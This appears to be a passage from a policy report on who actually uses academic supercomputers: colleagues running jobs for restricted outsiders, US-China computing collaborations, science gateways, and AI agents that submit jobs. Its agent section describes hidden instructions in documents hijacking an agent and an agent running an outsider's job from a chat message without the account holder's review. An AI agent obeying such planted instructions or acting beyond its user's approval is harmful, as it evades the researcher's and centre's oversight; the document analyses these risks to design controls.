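Paperwork probably does the most harm. Since July 2025, Tufts' *HPC Course Policy* has required a new course request every semester, four weeks before classes start. An adjunct hired two weeks before term can't meet that deadline, although Tufts promised to be flexible at first. Under the ACCESS email rule, one student's Gmail address can keep a latecomer out of the class. Students at colleges outside Internet2 have to register separately, and council members said that registering 30 of them was too hard, with somebody calling it a "nightmare". Some centres then require their own second login,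 and ACCESS staff suspected that people were getting lost between the two.

These controls set how long an account lasts, how much it can do and who must vouch for it, but they don't show a centre whose work Sam is running while the account is open. End dates and small quotas are still worth having for classes, where they are easy to apply and the computing is limited. For visitors, the most useful addition would be to ask for the home institution as well as the host, and to check both. An honest visitor can answer in a few seconds, and the question would have put Chen's other university on record.

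## Jobs run by an approved colleague for someone outside

Suppose Chen named the listed university and ACCESS refused the account. Chen could still email Priya an input file and ask for the results. Priya would log in as herself, run the job on Hale's project and send back the output. This is proxy access, which doesn't need a borrowed password or a false record.

### What the centre can see

Chen and Priya exchange files by email or through a shared folder, neither of which the centre handles. On the cluster, Priya copies files in, submits a job and copies files out, as she does most days. An input file is usually a page of settings with no author's name.

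Stricter logins don't help when an approved colleague, Priya, runs jobs for someone outside, because a certificate or a face scan would only confirm that she is Priya. Methods for detecting shared accounts don't help either, since she does all the typing from her usual places.

The outsider gets less than an account would give. Chen can't experiment freely, because every change takes another email and Priya may not answer until Monday. Priya also sees what goes in and what comes out, and the computing hours come out of Hale's credits. Nextgov/FCW quoted a letter in which the House Select Committee on China feared that Chinese organisations could run simulations and train AI models on American machines without buying controlled chips. A colleague could run some simulations as a favour, but could hardly train a large model, because the project would run out of credits and Hale would ask why.

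The letter also asked NSF to keep Chinese entities off the machines "regardless of any partnership with a U.S.-based PI", in the words of the House Select Committee on China. Closing their accounts would formally meet that request, but Priya would keep her login and the partnership would continue, so she could still run jobs for them.

### From co-author to paid front

Most proxy access is harmless, and much of it is ordinary scientific collaboration. Cases differ in how well the approved colleague understands the job, whether the job belongs to the approved project, and who gets the results.

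| What happens | Does Priya understand the job? | Part of the project? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A co-author prepares the input for one figure in a joint paper, and Hale knows | Yes | Yes | Ordinary science |
| A colleague abroad, whom nobody has declared, suggests runs and gets the raw results | Yes | Yes | Harmless, unless the colleague's employer is on a restricted list |
| A colleague sends a finished program and Priya runs it without knowing what is in it | No | She assumes so | Careless, even if the program is innocent |
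| A friend needs fifty hours for something else | Perhaps | No | Misuse, though often trivial |
| An organisation that could not get an account pays Priya to run its jobs | Perhaps | No | A paid front |

The cases in the first and last rows can look identical on the cluster. Priya's emails would show the difference, but the centre should not read them without a strong reason.

The unread program is the hardest case to judge, because scientists routinely run programs they haven't read. Hale's group probably uses a simulation package with several hundred thousand lines of code, and nobody expects Priya to have read them. But thousands of other people use that package, and anyone can inspect it. If Chen sends a compiled program, which is hard for people to read, Priya has only Chen's description to go on. The program would also run with all the permissions of her account, so it could copy the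 group's files.

Input files for a standard package are much easier to check. They list details such as the material and temperature, so Priya could usually tell from ten minutes' reading whether a job had anything to do with batteries.

There seems to be no public case of an approved user being paid to run jobs on an academic cluster for an outsider. The nearest thing to evidence of demand is a Chinese government circular described in *Containment Breach*, a report by the House Select Committee on China about research funded by the US Department of Energy. According to the committee, the circular encourages Chinese scholars abroad to accept commissioned research from organisations in China and to use foreign laboratories' equipment for China's benefit. If so, some researchers have probably had such requests. The circular doesn't show how many agreed, and it would also cover much ordinary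 consulting. It is a poor reason to suspect any particular Chinese scientist, who may never have heard of it.

### American papers, Chinese supercomputers

The best-documented example of computing through a colleague runs the other way, with the restricted machines in China and the outsiders in America.

In March 2025 the Daily Caller News Foundation published *Pentagon, Energy Dept. Nuclear Research Projects Tapped Sanctioned Chinese Communist Party Supercomputers*, a count of American-funded research that had relied on Chinese supercomputers under US sanctions. Its reporters searched government websites and scholarly databases for federally funded research, then compared the results with the Commerce Department's list of sanctioned organisations. This was possible because scientists customarily thank the computing centres they have used at the end of a paper. For example, a 2020 paper on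 metal alloys, by a Chinese team and an American professor with several Pentagon grants, credits the TianHe-1 machine in Changsha, which the Commerce Department had listed five years earlier.

The reporters found 102 projects that involved at least one of five centres in Beijing, Changsha, Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Tianjin. The Pentagon had funded at least 25, and the Energy Department or its laboratories had supported at least 77. The Guangzhou centre, home of TianHe-2, once the world's fastest computer, accounted for 68 of the 102.

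The Daily Caller News Foundation says it made the count, which is often attributed to L.J. Eads, a former Air Force intelligence analyst. It says Eads reviewed the count and judged most of the work to have both civilian and military uses. The Washington Times (2025) credited Eads with uncovering the links, while noting that the work expanded on the earlier article. It also described the 25 papers as coming from universities and the 77 as coming from national laboratories, rather than dividing them by funder. The division by funder is probably right, since the original article gives examples of each kind.

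The totals are approximate for two other reasons:

- The Commerce Department did not list all five centres at once. It listed Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin in 2015 but Shenzhen only in 2021, in a batch of seven organisations covered by ITPro's *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities*. A paper from 2018 that credited Shenzhen would not have involved a listed machine at the time.
- The article gives 29 projects for Argonne, 22 for Los Alamos (the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico) and 26 for Oak Ridge. These add up to exactly 77, so a paper that two of the laboratories shared may have counted twice. At least one such paper exists. *Containment Breach* describes a 2023 study with authors from both Oak Ridge and Argonne and computations on TianHe-1A.

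Neither problem changes the main finding, which is that dozens of American-funded papers openly credit these machines.

### Who ran the jobs

All three laboratories denied that their people had used the Chinese computers. An Argonne spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the laboratory's own staff had used neither the sanctioned centres nor their machines. When asked, Argonne did not say whether it had supported research in which colleagues in China used them.

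An Oak Ridge spokesperson said that no US researchers had worked on the Chinese machines, but that Chinese scientists had done open experiments on an Oak Ridge instrument and analysed the data on computers in China. Los Alamos said that some of its staff had helped to interpret results. It also said that one staff member had written a large open-source code that space physicists use, including on a sanctioned machine, and had joined one paper as a co-author to make sure the code was working properly.

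These replies are plausible, and they describe proxy access exactly. A scientist in China with a legitimate account ran the calculation, and an American who would not have been allowed to use the machine, or would not have wanted to, shared in the result. The Los Alamos case resembles the third row of the table with the countries reversed, except that the code was public and the people who ran it presumably understood it.

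The laboratories could deny using the machines and still have benefited from them. Eads called this a loophole, because it lets American researchers "circumvent restrictions by outsourcing computations to China". Some may have done that, but an acknowledgment shows only that somebody on the team computed in Guangzhou, not who set the task. If a Chinese group designed the study, ran it in China and asked an American to help interpret it, the American did not outsource any computation.

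The practice also probably did not break the law. The Entity List restricts exports to listed organisations, and an American who publishes with somebody who computes at one has not necessarily exported anything. Code that anyone can download is generally outside the export rules, but sending a controlled program to Guangzhou could break them.

Senator Mike Lee, who chairs the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which oversees the Energy Department, wrote to the directors of the three laboratories on 26 March. The committee's one-sentence statement referred to "research collaborations leveraging PRC-based supercomputers" but did not say that Americans had used them. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mike Lee Wants To Know Why US Nuclear Research Projects Are Tapping*, Lee's letter to Argonne cited a 2022 study of the metal molybdenum under high pressure. The study's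 simulations ran in Guangzhou, and two of the Chinese institutes that took part were on the Entity List.

According to ExchangeMonitor's *Senate Energy chair Lee seeks answers on lab researchers using Chinese computers* (2025), Lee gave the directors until 5 April to answer four questions. Lee asked whether each laboratory required researchers to disclose any use of foreign supercomputers, whether it had checked if federally funded work broke export law or sanctions, what it had done to prevent collaboration with the Chinese centres, and whether it would make disclosure mandatory.

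The first question is the right one, but a researcher whose co-author ran the job in Guangzhou could truthfully answer that they had not used a foreign supercomputer. It would be better to ask where the team did its computing and who ran it.

The laboratories' answers do not seem to be public. Lee then turned to Chinese nationals working inside the laboratories. He introduced a bill on that in March 2025, and wrote again to the Energy Secretary in June 2026 with Senator Tom Cotton. By then Democrats on Lee's committee were blocking the bill, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026).

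### Co-authors and computing access

*Containment Breach*, which two House committees released in December 2025, has much larger numbers, most of them about co-authorship. Eads contributed funding data and software to the analysis, so it isn't fully independent of the earlier work.

| Papers with Energy Department support, June 2023 to June 2025 | Number | What they show about computing |
|---|---|---|
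| With any Chinese partner | About 4,350 | Nothing |
| With a partner in China's "defense research and industrial base" | About 2,200 | Nothing |
| With one of the Seven Sons universities | Over 150 | Nothing |
| With China's nuclear weapons complex or its affiliates | At least 24 | Nothing, unless the paper credits a machine |
| Crediting a listed Chinese supercomputer | "Multiple", with five described | Somebody on the team computed there |
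| With a Chinese partner, and crediting an American cluster | At least three described | Somebody on the team computed there |

The second row covers more than its label suggests, because the committee counts any university that China's defence-industry administration helps to run, including Peking and Tsinghua, two of the country's leading universities. One of its case studies is a paper on biodiversity and nitrogen pollution, included because a state oil company's research institute took part. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, found about 1,400 papers with Chinese partners in a similar count of Pentagon-funded work.

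The 77 Energy Department projects date from 2016 to 2024, an average of between eight and nine a year. In the committee's period, the department supported more than 2,000 papers a year with Chinese partners. On these figures, perhaps one such paper in 250 credited a sanctioned Chinese supercomputer, though the periods differ and acknowledgments are voluntary.

The three papers that credit American clusters are the closest to the concern about ACCESS. One, a 2025 study of alloys, links its computing time at NERSC to the work of Ames National Laboratory, the American partner, in its acknowledgment. Another, a 2024 paper from Oak Ridge and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, credits Oak Ridge's own cluster and NERSC.

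The third is a 2023 machine-learning paper with authors from Princeton, ByteDance, Baidu, the National University of Defense Technology and other institutions. It credits a cluster in San Diego through ACCESS, TACC's Frontera, machines at Rutgers and Princeton, and two commercial platforms. The acknowledgments don't show who used which machine. The simplest explanation is that each group used the machines it already had. In that case, authors from a sanctioned military university shared in results from an NSF-funded cluster without needing accounts on it. This is probably the clearest public example of what account screening misses, though the collaboration may well have been ordinary science.

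The House Select Committee on China also counts the use of published software as access. Researchers at China's nuclear weapons complex published a 2025 paper on high-altitude nuclear explosions, using software that the Energy Department had helped to fund at two American universities. The paper seems to have no American co-author. Anybody with a copy of the software can run it on their own machine, so this case does not involve accounts or colleagues. It is a reason to think harder about which software to publish. The committee's conclusion that the department "has permitted access" to its computing resources, "directly or indirectly", combines weak vetting of collaborators with leaks through publications and open software.

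### A professor who went to prison

American prosecutors have won one well-known case against an academic who gave restricted work to people the rules excluded, but it concerned data rather than computing time.

John Reece Roth was a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee and part-owner of a small company that won an Air Force contract in 2004 to develop plasma devices for controlling unmanned aircraft. Roth let two graduate assistants, an Iranian and a Chinese national, work on the project, and in May 2006 took sensitive project documents on a lecture tour of China, according to Courthouse News. A jury convicted him in September 2008 after a seven-day trial, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University of Tennessee Professor Convicted of Arms Export Violations* (2008). He received a 48-month sentence, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in January 2011.

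Fox News' *Ex-Professor Gets 4 Years for Passing U.S. Military Secrets* described Roth's prosecution as the first use of the arms export law against sharing data, rather than hardware, with foreigners at a university. Two details matter for Priya. Iran Times reported that witnesses at the trial said Roth had at first tried to keep the sensitive part of the work to an American student, and that nobody suggested the two foreign students had done anything wrong. Roth, the approved person, carried the whole legal risk. He also argued that he should have been acquitted because he didn't know the law and lacked intent, but he lost.

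Priya would face far less legal risk for running a battery simulation than Roth did, because his data was under arms export control and most academic output isn't. Prosecutors would have to show that she had sent someone controlled data or software, or that running the job was a service to a person under sanctions. Otherwise, the likely penalty would be losing her account.

### One yes in twenty

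An outsider needs only one approved colleague who is willing to run the job. If each of *n* colleagues would independently agree with probability *p*, the chance that all of them refuse is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 colleagues and a 2% chance for each, that is about 33%.

Nobody has measured *p* for running jobs, and it must depend heavily on the request. The rows below are illustrations:

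| Chance that each colleague agrees | 5 colleagues | 20 colleagues | 100 colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (perhaps a paid front) | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 2% (perhaps an odd favour) | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 20% (perhaps help with a calculation for a paper) | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The formula assumes that the outsider asks everybody, that everybody has an account with hours to spare, that each person is equally likely to agree, and that they decide independently. The last two assumptions are unrealistic, and they bias the result in opposite directions.

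Colleagues differ in how likely they are to agree. If 19 of the 20 would never agree and the last would agree 40% of the time, the average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one agrees is 40%. Their decisions are also related. Suppose that half the time a recent scandal has frightened the whole department and nobody would agree, and that otherwise each would agree with probability 4%. The average is again 2%, but the chance that at least one agrees is about 28%.

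The simple sum also leaves out the risk that someone reports the request. Suppose that Chen asks the twenty people in a department one at a time, stopping at the first yes or the first report, and that each person has a 2% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of reporting the request. The chance of getting a yes first is 2/7 × (1 − 0.93²⁰), or about 22%, and the chance of being reported first is about 55%. A centre can't do much about the most obliging person in a department, but it can make reporting easy.

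### Controls and their cost to normal science

ACCESS's new declarations cover only international users who have accounts. A PI could also name anyone at a restricted institution who supplies inputs for the project or receives its results before publication. This would add a line or two to the progress report that Hale already writes. Honest PIs would fill it in, but a PI paid to act as a front would leave it blank. The House committee complains that universities' disclosure forms also rely on self-reporting and that hardly anyone verifies them.

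**Attestation.** Someone who has signed a statement about restricted institutions will find it hard to plead ignorance later, as Roth did. NSF's ban on collaborations relies on certifications in the same way. Signed statements don't reveal anything about the job itself.

**Job purpose.** Asking each project once a quarter about its few largest jobs would be more useful than requiring a sentence of explanation with every job. A researcher may submit two hundred jobs a week from one script, and the script would soon supply the same sentence each time. The quarterly question would still miss smaller uses, such as fifty hours of computing for a friend.

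**Output review.** Some centres that hold confidential medical data check files before they leave. On a general cluster, reviewers would have to read enormous files of numbers, from which they couldn't tell who wanted the results. Checking published papers takes much less work, and the news foundation found its 102 projects this way. But the committee notes that collaborations often become visible only when the papers appear, sometimes years after the grant began. The check also finds only people who write down what they did, like the scientists who credited TianHe-2 in print. Someone paid to run jobs for an outsider would not acknowledge the outsider in a paper.

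The objection to all of this is that it mainly burdens people in the first two rows of the table. According to the committee's summary, the Association of American Universities argues that most researchers act in good faith, that violations are rare and that too much regulation would stifle collaboration. The committee calls the existing safeguards "largely performative" and adds that a partner gains things that never reach the published paper, such as raw data, failed attempts and the chance to ask questions.

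The committee is right about that last point, which also applies to a colleague who receives simulation results a year before anyone else. But the committee measured papers, and neither side has measured gains or losses. The committee says no study supports the claim that Americans gain as much as their Chinese partners do. There seems to be no comparable study of the losses either, only case studies.

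Workload is a better guide to what is practical. During the committee's two-year period, the Energy Department's research security office had two contract analysts for Chinese-language material. If they had checked all 4,350 papers, each would have had about 21 a week, or less than two hours per paper. The papers with the Seven Sons and the nuclear weapons complex come to fewer than one a week per analyst. A small staff could therefore check papers with only the most serious institutions, and this would not affect Lindqvist.

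The committee chairman's preferred remedy is the SAFE Research Act, which would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with organisations that a foreign adversary controls and that pose a security risk. The ban would be easy to enforce against co-authors, because their names are in print. It would end open collaborations with those organisations but do little about a front whose name never appears in print beside the client's.

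The problems in the second and third rows of the table are easier to remedy. Centres could tell users not to run a compiled program from a single colleague unless they can see its source code, which is good security advice anyway. They could also name someone outside the research group whom users can ask about odd requests. An "ask your PI" rule wouldn't help Sam, who might get such a request from Hale.

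## Science gateways, service accounts and AI agents

A science gateway is a website where visitors fill in a form and get back the results of a computation, which the cluster usually runs under a single account for all of them. ACCESS approves of gateways running jobs for other people, although Priya would be breaking the rules if she ran Chen's job on Hale's project. Gateways let people use a supercomputer without learning how one works, and many of those people would never apply for an account. The drawback is that the scheduler records each job under the gateway's name, not the person's.

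### One form, one account

Suppose Hale turns the battery model into a gateway for other chemists, and Okafor, a lecturer Hale has never met, wants to use it. ACCESS's *Science Gateways for Developers and Operators* describes this arrangement, though parts of the document date from XSEDE, the programme that ACCESS replaced.

1. Hale obtains an allocation, registers the gateway and requests a community account, which is one account on the cluster for all the gateway's visitors. Under ACCESS's *Request Science Gateway Community Accounts*, the request goes to the centre that owns the machine.
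2. Okafor creates a login on Hale's website. Okafor doesn't need an ACCESS ID, and Hale decides what the sign-up page asks for.
3. Okafor picks a material and a temperature and presses a button.
4. The gateway's software writes a job script, connects to the cluster as the community account and submits the job.
5. The scheduler records the community account's name and charges Hale's project.
6. The gateway sends ACCESS a separate report that links the job to Okafor's username on the website.
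7. When the job ends, the gateway collects the output and Okafor downloads it.

Okafor never logs in to the cluster and can run only the few programs that Hale offers. Hale's developers can log in to the community account, which holds every visitor's input and output files, so they are best placed to notice an odd request.

### How the visitor's name travels

Step 6 is needed because a scheduler doesn't record who started a gateway job. *Improving Science Gateways usage reporting for XSEDE* describes a workaround in which gateways send this information through a separate channel and XSEDE later joins it to the scheduler's records. In the version that XSEDE presented to gateway operators, each gateway generates its own key once and uses it to report on every job.

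This system was built mainly to count people. ACCESS reports the number of different users each quarter to NSF to justify its spending on gateways. It requires the username with each job, but only recommends that operators keep a log and be able to block a particular visitor. ACCESS can't use a username such as "okafor7" to check a person against a list, but staff can ask Hale who that is.

The report can also arrive too late or contain nothing useful. Pulsar, which runs jobs on remote clusters for the biology platform Galaxy, has code for XSEDE that submits the job first and reports the visitor's email address afterwards. If the code has no address, it sends a placeholder that begins with "unknown". All these visitors would look like one person in the totals.

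If Okafor had an ordinary account, the centre would have Okafor's name and email address before the first job, a PI would have vouched for Okafor, and staff could block Okafor without asking Hale. Some gateways offer this option. According to Apache Airavata's *Use Your Allocation for Jobs*, visitors to gateways built on that software can use the common login or connect their own account by installing a key that the gateway uses. If they connect their own account, the scheduler records the right person, but the gateway can log in to that account.

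ACCESS also has an intermediate arrangement in which a gateway may require heavy users to obtain their own allocation. Their jobs then run under the community account but draw on their own project. The heaviest users have therefore at least been through an application.

### Two views of gateways

In September 2025, NSF directed centres to keep people associated with four restricted lists from getting "access to equipment" that NSF had paid for. According to ACCESS's published notes from a council meeting held the same day as the directive, NSF staff did not think gateways were an issue, because a gateway is a portal and gives nobody direct access to the hardware.

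ACCESS's cybersecurity staff were more concerned. In comments that a colleague relayed to the council in February 2026, they expected NSF's new rules on international users to be hard to enforce on gateways that are open to the public. If a gateway could not track its users and match each job to a visitor, ACCESS might have to shut it down. The alternative was to make every visitor register with ACCESS and run jobs under their own credentials, which the staff thought "arguably defeats the purpose of such gateways".

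NSF's staff had considered whether the rule covers gateways, while the cybersecurity staff had considered whether anyone could enforce it if it did. The first question depends on what "access" means. If it means a login, NSF's staff were right. But the House committee was worried about Chinese organisations running simulations on American machines, and somebody can get the results of a simulation without a login. On NSF's reading, the directive wouldn't cover Chen's emailed input files either.

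The council left gateways out of its plans for now, for the same reason that NSF's staff had given. At the same meeting, one member asked about ACCESS's own services, such as running code through Pegasus, which manages multi-step computations. The allocations staff weren't much worried, because those users can't connect to the supercomputers by SSH. That is a weak reason, because SSH is only one way to get a program onto a machine, and someone who can run their own code through a web service has most of what an account would give them. Okafor's choice of material and temperature is nearly harmless by comparison. It would make more sense to ask whether visitors can supply their own code and how many hours they can use.

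The cybersecurity staff's two options also leave out one that would take less work. Visitors could log in to the gateway with an ACCESS ID while their jobs still ran under the community account. Operators would then have a name and email address for every visitor, without anyone having to create thousands of accounts on each machine. ACCESS already lets gateways use its login service but doesn't require it. Some casual visitors would give up at the registration page, which is a loss for a site meant for teaching.

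The council did not discuss gateways on 3 March, when it approved its plan for international users. ACCESS mentioned gateways only briefly in the notes it published in July, shortly before the new process was due to start.

Centres can also ask gateway users to agree to follow export controls. Jetstream2 (2025) recommends that the gateways it hosts add a paragraph on this to their terms of use. In the suggested wording, users agree to ensure that their project doesn't violate the end-use restrictions in Part 744 of the export regulations, which contains the Entity List. Few chemists will know what that means, and a user who does know can still agree falsely.

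### Accounts without a person

Some research groups need an account that isn't tied to one person. For example, an instrument may have to send data to the cluster every night, and the transfers shouldn't stop when the student who set them up graduates. The usual solution is a service account, which a program or team uses. Under the University of Maine's *HPC Acceptable Use Policy*, people may use only their own accounts, even within one lab, but a PI who needs a service account can discuss it with an administrator.

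An approved service account is better than a shared password because the centre knows that several people may be using it. Staff can limit what the account does and ask the PI about it. The scheduler's records still don't show which team member started a job, so staff can find out only if the team keeps its own log.

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) bans group accounts but runs one service that works in a similar way, with much better records than most labs would keep.

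### Argonne's model service, from login to log

Many researchers now want to send questions to a large AI model without renting one from a company. Several academic and government centres therefore run models on their own clusters and accept requests over the internet. Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues (2025), in *FIRST*, describe Argonne's system. On its cluster called Sophia, a request works like this:

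1. The researcher logs in through Globus, a service that many research centres use for logins and file transfers, and receives an access token. This is a string of characters that stands in for the login for a limited time.
2. The researcher's program sends a question to Argonne's gateway with the token attached. The gateway runs on a separate machine outside the cluster.
3. The gateway checks the token, looks up the user and decides whether they may use that model. It also logs the user's activity in a database.
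4. The gateway passes the question to Sophia under an identity that belongs to the service's administrators. Ordinary users can't contact the cluster's end of the service directly, and it will run only functions that the administrators have registered beforehand.
5. The model's answer comes back by the same route.

In about ten months from July 2024, the service handled 8.7 million requests from 76 people. More than half of the requests, 4.6 million, arrived in 49 batches, and each batch ran as one job. The scheduler's records would therefore show very little of what people were doing, but the gateway's database lists a user for every request. ACCESS's cybersecurity staff wanted this sort of record from science gateways.

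The token works only for the model service, so somebody who borrowed Priya's token could query a model in her name but couldn't log in to Sophia or read her files. It lasts 48 hours, but the user's software can renew it automatically. The credential used for renewal expires only after six months without use, according to ALCF's user guide, but ALCF also requires a fresh login every 30 days, which is the limit that matters in practice. If Priya left and her university closed her account, her program might keep getting answers for several weeks unless Argonne also removed her. By comparison, an Isambard certificate lasts 12 hours. Michael Papka, ALCF's director, presents the long-lived tokens as a deliberate choice to suit scientists.

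In June 2026, Papka said that researchers at other Energy Department laboratories who work on the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science, also log in with their own laboratory's account, and that Argonne adds them to a list (Woodie, 2026, *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*). They don't necessarily need an ALCF account, so Argonne relies on their home laboratories for whatever vetting they have had. This may be an exception, because in August Salim (2026), in *ALCF Inference Service*, gave the general rule that users log in with Argonne or ALCF credentials.

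Jetstream2 is more open. According to its *Inference Service Overview*, anybody with an ACCESS account can use its models without charge and without spending a project's hours. This is a small exception to the rule that an ACCESS ID alone brings no computing time, so a PI may not have vetted the user. The risk is low because anybody can download the same models and run them elsewhere. Staff can also read users' exchanges with the models to check for rule violations.

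According to Jetstream2's *Access the Inference Service APIs*, programs outside the centre's networks need a token tied to an ACCESS login. Programs on those networks need no token, and their requests give the model servers a network address but no user's name.

### Agents that submit jobs

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands, reading the results and trying again. Priya could ask one to get a battery simulation working, and it would write the script, submit the job, read the error message and submit a corrected version. It might run twenty jobs while she was at lunch.

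AI agents generally act with the researcher's own permissions. At Purdue University in Indiana, the research computing centre (RCAC) publishes a tool that lets an agent submit, monitor and cancel jobs. The tool runs on the researcher's computer and uses their existing SSH connection, so the agent "has the same access you have over SSH", according to the centre's *RCAC MCP Servers*. RCAC says the agent's activity on the cluster looks like ordinary SSH commands.

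*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a more controlled version. The user logs in through CILogon, the platform issues a token in that user's name, and every agent in the user's workspace runs with it. The designers deliberately avoided a shared account. The scheduler and the audit trail attribute an agent's job to the user, and the agent can't do anything the user couldn't. This makes the responsible person much easier to find than with a gateway, though the record doesn't show whether the user or the agent decided to submit the job.

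| Arrangement | Name in the scheduler's record | Where to find who asked for the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | The account holder | The same record, if nobody else was involved |
| Science gateway with a community account | The gateway | The gateway's own logins, and its report to ACCESS |
| Service account | The service account | The team's notes, if it keeps any |
| Argonne's model service | The service | The service's database |
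| Agent with a researcher's token | The researcher | The agent's history, if the researcher kept it |

Usage patterns may reveal agents. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) found that agents cancelled jobs at 4.4 times the human rate and checked on the scheduler 3.18 times for every job they submitted, against 1.87 times for people. Those are averages, and a person whose script often cancels jobs and checks the scheduler could look much the same. Agents will probably also make shared accounts harder to detect. A method trained on Priya's usual commands could mistake her agent for another person, and an agent working on several machines at once would trigger a check for overlapping sessions.

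### Narrow and expiring permissions

According to *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), once a user starts an agent, the agent has all of the user's authority over files, tools and network connections. The centre has checked the user's identity, but nothing continuously checks whether the agent's actions fit the task.

A better arrangement would give the agent only the permissions its task needs. Priya might let it submit jobs to the battery project, up to fifty hours, until Friday. She delegates this permission by logging in herself, so the agent never has her password. The agent can't delete the group's data, and its permission expires, so an agent she forgot about loses access automatically. If somebody steals the agent's token, they can use at most fifty hours on one project.

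Parts of this already exist:

- Jefferson Lab's *Obtaining API Keys* describes keys for its model service that researchers can give to bots. The laboratory ties each key to a CILogon identity, and can cap its budget or cancel it.
- *Diamond Agent* (2026) presents a system through which one agent runs jobs on several supercomputers. Fixed rules, which the AI can't talk its way round, check whether each request is feasible and within the user's credits.
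- Globus has extended its login service to cover non-human agents, according to the programme for Globus' *ISS26* (2026), a conference.

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* proposes that centres treat agents as a kind of user, with their own interfaces and policies. If an agent had its own identity linked to Priya's, the record could show that the agent was acting for her. OAuth, the standard underlying OpenID Connect, already has an extension that lets a token identify both the agent and the user.

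None of this identifies whoever asked Priya's agent for the work. Suppose she connects it to her group's chat channel, and Chen asks for a run there. The agent submits it with Priya's token, and Priya may never read the message. The agent is then acting as a science gateway, but without the registration, the fixed menu of programs or the report to ACCESS.

Chen might not need an invitation. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, warns that documents and web pages can contain hidden instructions that take over an agent. The outsider in the previous section needed a colleague to agree to run the job, but an agent could run it without anyone's agreement.

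### What centres allow

Centres disagree about how much agents may do. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* allows an agent to run a command only if the user has reviewed and approved it. The university also prohibits agents from submitting jobs independently, running unattended or starting other agents. Under its *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*, a safeguard that exists only in the agent's instructions doesn't count as human oversight. One reason for the university's rules is that staff may find it difficult to reconstruct an agent's actions afterwards.

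Purdue, by contrast, supplies the tools. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* makes users accountable for everything an agent does under their account, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". It tells them to have the agent ask before deleting anything and to set a time limit on every job. Purdue also logs the contents of job scripts, so its staff have more information than a username.

Harvard's research computing group, FASRC, likewise makes account holders responsible for monitoring their agents. CHTC, the computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wants agents to help prepare jobs and fix problems but not to run the scientific work directly.

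Arizona's rule is safer in theory but hard to enforce, because an agent on somebody's laptop sends the same commands as its owner would. Arizona would mostly learn of a violation when the agent caused trouble. A researcher with accounts at both universities would have to change the agent's settings for each cluster and might forget.

LUMI has the clearest rule on identity. Its terms forbid sharing credentials, and they count giving an agent access to LUMI as sharing if the agent runs on a system that the user doesn't control, such as an online chatbot. An agent on the user's own computer is allowed, even though the text it reads may go to an outside company that runs the model. It is sensible to base the rule on who controls the system, because a company with a working key could use the account itself.

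ACCESS's rule predates most of this guidance. Since December 2025 at the latest, its acceptable use policy has forbidden users to let "automated processes not initiated by you" use their accounts. The policy presumably allows an agent that Priya started, but it is less clear whether she initiated a job that the agent submitted overnight in response to a message from Chen.

### Nationality rules for visitors and software

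If a gateway allows anonymous use, the centre has no name, employer or citizenship to check. It can screen Hale, who runs the gateway, and it can refuse connections from some countries, though location checks have their usual weaknesses. The form could ask about citizenship, but nobody could confirm the answer. When a foreign colleague joins an ordinary project, by contrast, the PI usually knows something about them.

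That seems sufficient for a gateway like Hale's. The visitors can run only one battery model with a few settings, and checking all of their passports would take more work than the risk justifies. Visitors who can run their own code, or who use more than a modest number of hours, are effectively users. They should log in with an identity that somebody can check, and the centre should apply the same rule to them as to other users.

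Software has no nationality, so a rule about agents has to apply to the people around them. The developer's country matters less than whether the developer has access to the machine. Jetstream2 offers a model from Alibaba, a Chinese company, but runs it in its own data centre in Indiana and sends Alibaba none of the users' questions, so Alibaba has no access to the machine. An American company's chatbot that held Priya's SSH key would be a bigger problem, at least under LUMI's rule.

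The account holder and whoever gives the agent its tasks matter more. The centre has already screened the account holder. To identify whoever gives the tasks, it could require any agent that takes requests from more than one person to register as a gateway and attach the requester's name to each job. Most researchers would probably comply if registering took a few minutes, and Priya would have a reason to check who is in the chat channel. But somebody running jobs for a paying outsider would not register.
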